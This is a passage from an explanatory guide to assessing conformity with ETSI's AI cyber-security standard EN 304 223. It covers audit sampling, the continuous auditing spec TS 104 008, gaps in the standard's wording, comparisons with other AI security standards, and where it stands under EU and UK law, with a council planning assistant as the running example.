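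Some of these questions go beyond what the ETSI standard requires. For instance, an assessor can't refuse conformity under Principle 1 on the grounds that nobody staged an incident. The assessor should report that the council meets the provision but has no evidence of any effect. Under Principle 4, the assessor can insist on a test wherever the council counts human review as a control.

The assessor should also choose the samples directly from the system. If the council chooses which ten threat-model updates to show, it will pick ten that are in order. Suppose the council changed 40 settings last year and forgot to ask its four questions about some of them, say four settings. An assessor who exports the list of changes and checks ten at random has about a 30 per cent chance of missing all four omissions. With only 40 changes, it is worth checking every one.

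Another quick method is to follow one event through all four principles. The assessor could pick log entry 88214, in which the records system refused to let the assistant open somebody else's case, and ask to see:

- whether anyone reported the drainage report that caused it
- the account setting that blocked the request
- the row of the threat model that covers it, and whether the council added it to the year's count of attempts
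- what the caseworker saw on screen, and what she decided

This takes about an hour and shows whether the documents describe the system that is actually running.

### No agreed method of assessment yet

ETSI intends a separate specification, TS 104 216, to set out how assessors should check conformity. The introduction to the ETSI standard describes the specification in the present tense, but techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported in January 2026 that it was still in development. ETSI appears not to have published it by early December 2026, and no organisation appears to have announced certification against the standard.

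An organisation can still declare that it conforms, and it can hire an outside assessor to check. But two assessors may accept different evidence for the same provision. If a supplier advertises "ETSI-certified AI", the council should ask who issued the certificate and what method they used.

Certificates exist for other aspects of AI. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reports that the British standards body BSI now offers assurance for high-risk biometrics, language model performance and product risk management. A certificate in one of these subjects doesn't establish conformity with the ETSI standard, but the test results behind it may be useful evidence.

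### Why a one-off audit ages quickly

Zorz (2026) explains in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* that a certificate identifies the version and configuration somebody evaluated, but doesn't establish that the product is secure today. Most software diverges slowly from the evaluated version, but an AI system can change overnight when the provider replaces the model. If an assessor audits the planning assistant in March, the provider changes the model in June and the council switches on image input in September, the audit report matches the running system for only three months of the year.

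ETSI's answer is ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), numbered TS 104 008, which a different ETSI committee wrote. It isn't tied to one standard, so an organisation could use it for the ETSI standard, a law or its own policies. The method has five steps:

1. Choose the requirements.
2. Turn each one into a metric, with a threshold, a schedule and a way of measuring it. The people who will rely on the results approve these choices first.
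3. Have software collect the evidence and compare it with the threshold.
4. Issue a report that gives the system's current status and links to the evidence.
5. Correct any failure, and let the next cycle show whether the correction worked.

A cycle can start on a fixed date or after an event, such as a new model version or a security anomaly.

One of ETSI's two worked examples closely resembles the planning assistant. In it, an imagined company's assistant reads customers' support tickets, summarises them and drafts replies. Its answers and logs must not contain personal data in clear text. Software scans both for names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers every week and whenever the company deploys a new version. The limit is 0.5 per cent of outputs and log entries. The sample report records a rate of 0.3 per cent and labels the system "conformant". In the other example, a sales-forecasting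 model fails because its incoming data has drifted too far from its training data. Its status changes to non-conformant, and the company has eight days to retrain it.

Weekly checks can find faults much sooner than annual audits. Suppose that a change of model makes the planning assistant leak personal details, and that either kind of audit would detect the leak. If the change comes at a random time, a weekly check finds the leak after an average of three and a half days and about 38 applications, while an annual audit finds it after an average of six months and 2,000 applications.

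The metric in this example is also looser than the requirement, which is for no personal data at all. It allows one leak in every 200 outputs, or 20 applications a year for the council. ETSI justifies this by noting that scanners raise false alarms. That is a reason to check each alarm by hand, but a poor reason to tolerate real leaks. Scanners also miss leaks. If this one finds 60 per cent of them and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 0.3 per cent means a true rate of 0.5 per cent, which is the limit. The council should plant fake phone numbers in the logs and count how many the scanner finds, as it does with its caseworkers.

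TS 104 008 lets a provider assess itself, give its results to an independent assessor, or use either assessment as evidence for a certification body. In the last case, the certification body's systems could read the evidence continuously and renew or withdraw a "living certificate" automatically. Because the provider supplies the evidence, someone independent should occasionally check that the logs are complete.

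The specification suits Principle 2 best, because software can test permissions and output rules every night. It can also check that each changed setting has an entry in the threat model. Software can't judge whether the council seriously considered an online form before it bought a language model. The specification is also hard to adopt, because it needs continuous monitoring infrastructure and staff who can turn requirements into metrics. A small council could get much of the benefit by running its threat model's tests every Monday and after every change.

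Before an organisation can assess a system under TS 104 008, the system must also have a named risk owner with the authority to allocate resources and to accept or reduce risks. Principle 4 does not provide for such an accountable person.

### Faults in the wording

The word "appropriate" in provision 5.1.2-5, like "withstand" and "thorough", has no threshold, so two records managers could disagree about the same use of sensitive data. For any of these words, an assessor should ask for the council's written threshold, then judge separately whether it is defensible and whether the system meets it. If the council has no threshold, the assessor should record that first, because any verdict would only be the assessor's opinion.

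The definition of Affected Entities as those "not directly affected" causes more problems after the design phase. Provision 5.3.1-3 recommends supporting End-users and Affected Entities during and after a security incident. An objector whose medical details leak is not an End-user, because she has never used the assistant. Read literally, the definition also excludes her from Affected Entities, because the leak affects her directly. The provision also recommends agreeing the process in contracts with End-users, but she has no contract. The council should include her in its incident plan anyway.

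The exemption for academic research systems is reasonable in some cases, since a doctoral student testing a new attack shouldn't have to run a staff training programme. But the exemption exists because nobody will rely on these systems, and a research system can do harm without being deployed. If a university trains a prototype on the council's real case files, a thief can extract objectors' details from it just as they could from a live system. The exemption also mentions only academics, so it is unclear whether it covers a company's research laboratory.

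Prototypes are also sometimes put into real use. If the council later adopts the university's system, nobody will have done the assessment of need and risks that 5.1.2-1 requires before a decision to create a system. The sensible reading is that a council that adapts the prototype becomes a Developer and must do the assessment before deciding to adapt it. It should treat everything it inherits, including the training data, as an external component.

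Another fault is that the ETSI standard describes some of the provisions for Developers as "less applicable" to systems that involve open-source models, but doesn't list which. A Developer could use this sentence to excuse almost any omission, so an assessor should ask the Developer to justify each provision it sets aside.

### Whether ETSI should have set thresholds

These faults revive an old argument about whether a security standard should specify the required result or the measures to take. Most of the ETSI standard's design provisions specify results.

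The objections to this are mainly about enforcement. Langer and colleagues' warning about justifying human oversight in hindsight also applies to the word "withstand". Vague requirements also favour careless suppliers, who can claim the same conformity as careful ones while spending much less. Small organisations often want to be told what to do, and many respondents to the UK government's consultation thought the draft lacked detail.

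Defenders of general wording reply that fixed measures would soon be out of date. If ETSI had required a particular filter in 2025, organisations would now be buying one that adaptive attackers defeat. A numerical rule such as "fewer than 1 per cent of attacks may succeed" also means little without a description of the attacker, since a defence that stops nearly all fixed attacks can fail against adapted ones. General wording also lets the same text serve both a bank and a two-person firm. The AI Standards Hub, which promotes the use of AI standards, expects the ETSI standard to give organisations a common baseline for procurement, clarify roles and make it easier to provide evidence for audits.

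Both sides can cite EN 303 645, ETSI's voluntary 2020 baseline for consumer devices such as cameras and smart speakers. ETSI wrote that standard mainly in terms of outcomes too, and governments later based laws on it. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* gives the example of Australia, whose mandatory rules for smart devices took effect on 4 March 2026.

But Australia, like Britain before it, made only a small part of EN 303 645 compulsory. The rules cover passwords, a way to report vulnerabilities and a stated period of security updates, all of which a tester can check quickly. The closest equivalents in the AI standard, such as publishing a vulnerability disclosure policy (5.2.2-4) and telling users before a model changes (5.2.3-4), come from phases after design. Very little in the design phase would be as easy to enforce.

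ETSI also published a test specification for EN 303 645, about 14 months after the standard. If TS 104 216 followed after the same interval, it would appear in early 2027. ETSI could settle much of the dispute by using it to require each organisation to write down its own threshold, the attacker it assumes and the test it will run. Organisations would keep their flexibility, and assessors would have something to check.

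### What other bodies ask for

Several other documents cover parts of the same ground:

- **ISO/IEC 42001** (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI.
- **ISO/IEC 27090** is guidance on security threats to AI systems. It was still a draft in May 2026.
- **NIST's Cyber AI Profile** applies the institute's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST issued a preliminary draft in December 2025. The control overlays it has proposed for AI are also still in development.
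- **prEN 18282**, published in draft as CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, is meant to support the EU AI Act. CEN and CENELEC are the other two European standards organisations.
- **Singapore's Guidelines on Securing AI Systems** (2024) are voluntary advice from the country's Cyber Security Agency.

| Document | Staff training | Secure design | Threats and risks | Human responsibility |
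|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI standard | AI content for each role | Resistance to attack and failure; least privilege; audit trail | Threat analysis, repeated when settings change | Verified measures where oversight is a control; no named owner |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Competence and awareness in general | Documented requirements, design and testing, without a list of attacks | Risk assessment, plus effects on people and society | Assigned roles and responsibilities |
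| ISO/IEC 27090 (draft) | Not its main subject | Ways to detect and reduce each threat | Explains the threats and their consequences | Not its main subject |
| NIST profile and overlays (in development) | Part of the general framework | Security controls adapted to AI | Risk assessment within the general framework | Roles and authority for managing risk |
| prEN 18282 (draft) | No clause of its own | Measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each kind of attack | Vulnerabilities, threats and risks, then tests with acceptance criteria | Left to other standards |
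| Singapore's guidelines | Awareness and competence | Advice for each stage of the life cycle | Risk assessment at the planning stage | No guideline of its own |

The ETSI standard is the only finished text in the table that sets security requirements for AI systems on all four matters. The others are stronger on individual points, such as assigning responsibilities, which ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

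The CEN-CENELEC draft is more precise about attacks than the ETSI standard. It defines indirect prompt injection, which the ETSI standard only mentions, and its definition of data poisoning includes data that a system looks up while running, so a false rule in the council's policy library would count as poisoning. It also has clauses on acceptance criteria and on how much the tester should assume an attacker knows. Like the ETSI standard, it acknowledges that nobody can eliminate every risk. Where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use alternative measures if it justifies them in the technical documentation.

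Drafts change, so anyone who wants to cite one in a contract should check for a newer edition first.

### The legal position in the EU and the UK

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so the law is no more exact than the ETSI standard. A provider can gain certainty by following a harmonised standard, which is one that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. A system that conforms to such a standard is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law.

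The ETSI standard gives no such presumption, because it is a European Standard but not a harmonised one. Estonia's catalogue entry for it lists no directive or regulation that it supports. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems. ETSI has mapped the AI Act article by article to its own work, which may help a provider organise its evidence but has no legal effect.

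No other standard yet gives a presumption of conformity with Article 15. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission has cited the first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286:2026, but it concerns quality management under Article 17. The draft standard prEN 18282 is aimed at the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Its public enquiry in Germany closed in July 2026, according to DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), and a catalogue lists its publication date as 12 January 2027. Providers shouldn't rely on that date, because the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Even after publication, the standard will give no presumption until the Commission cites it.

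The missing standards were one reason why the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The current dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices and lifts

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. A system in use before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities have a separate rule. A council in the EU therefore can't assume that buying a system early will exempt that system.

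The planning assistant may not be high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting CVs and controlling access to essential services. Checking whether a planning application is complete doesn't obviously fit any of them, but a council in the EU should get legal advice and keep it on file.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU and applies in full from 11 December 2027. Under its Article 12, a high-risk AI product that meets the Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, provided the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection Article 15 requires. The manufacturer still has to address accuracy and robustness separately. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reports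 that ETSI began the approval process for these standards in August 2026. A council that builds an assistant for its own use probably isn't selling a product, but its software supplier may be.

The UK Code remains voluntary. In January 2026, techUK reported that the government would soon update it to align with the ETSI standard. An organisation that uses the Code should check which edition it has, although the wording of the four design principles barely changed between the two texts.

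### Which standard suits which organisation

| Organisation | Start with | Add |
|---|---|---|
| A council or small firm that builds on a rented model | The ETSI standard, or the UK Code in Britain, with the ETSI guide | Its own written thresholds |
| A large organisation with many AI systems, whose customers want a certificate | ISO/IEC 42001 | The ETSI standard for each system, because a well-managed organisation can still run an insecure one |
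| A provider of high-risk AI in the EU | EN 18286 for quality management, and the draft prEN 18282 for security | The ETSI standard for staff training |
| A company that sells software products in the EU | The Cyber Resilience Act and its standards | The ETSI standard for attacks on the model |
| An organisation that already uses NIST's framework | NIST's profile and overlays | The ETSI standard as a checklist while these are in development |
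| An organisation in Singapore | Singapore's guidelines | The ETSI standard where a customer wants firm requirements |
| A supplier that updates its model every few weeks | Whichever of these applies | TS 104 008 |

For the council, the ETSI standard is the best choice because it is free, finished and short enough for one person to check. The council can also use the standard in its contract with the supplier. A clause that only requires the assistant to "comply with EN 304 223" would bring all of the standard's vague words into the contract. A better clause might read: "The supplier will give us evidence for each 'shall' in EN 304 223 V2.1.1 that applies to it. Before any change of model, it will run the tests in Schedule 2 and send us the results. If a test fails, the change will not go live until we agree in writing."
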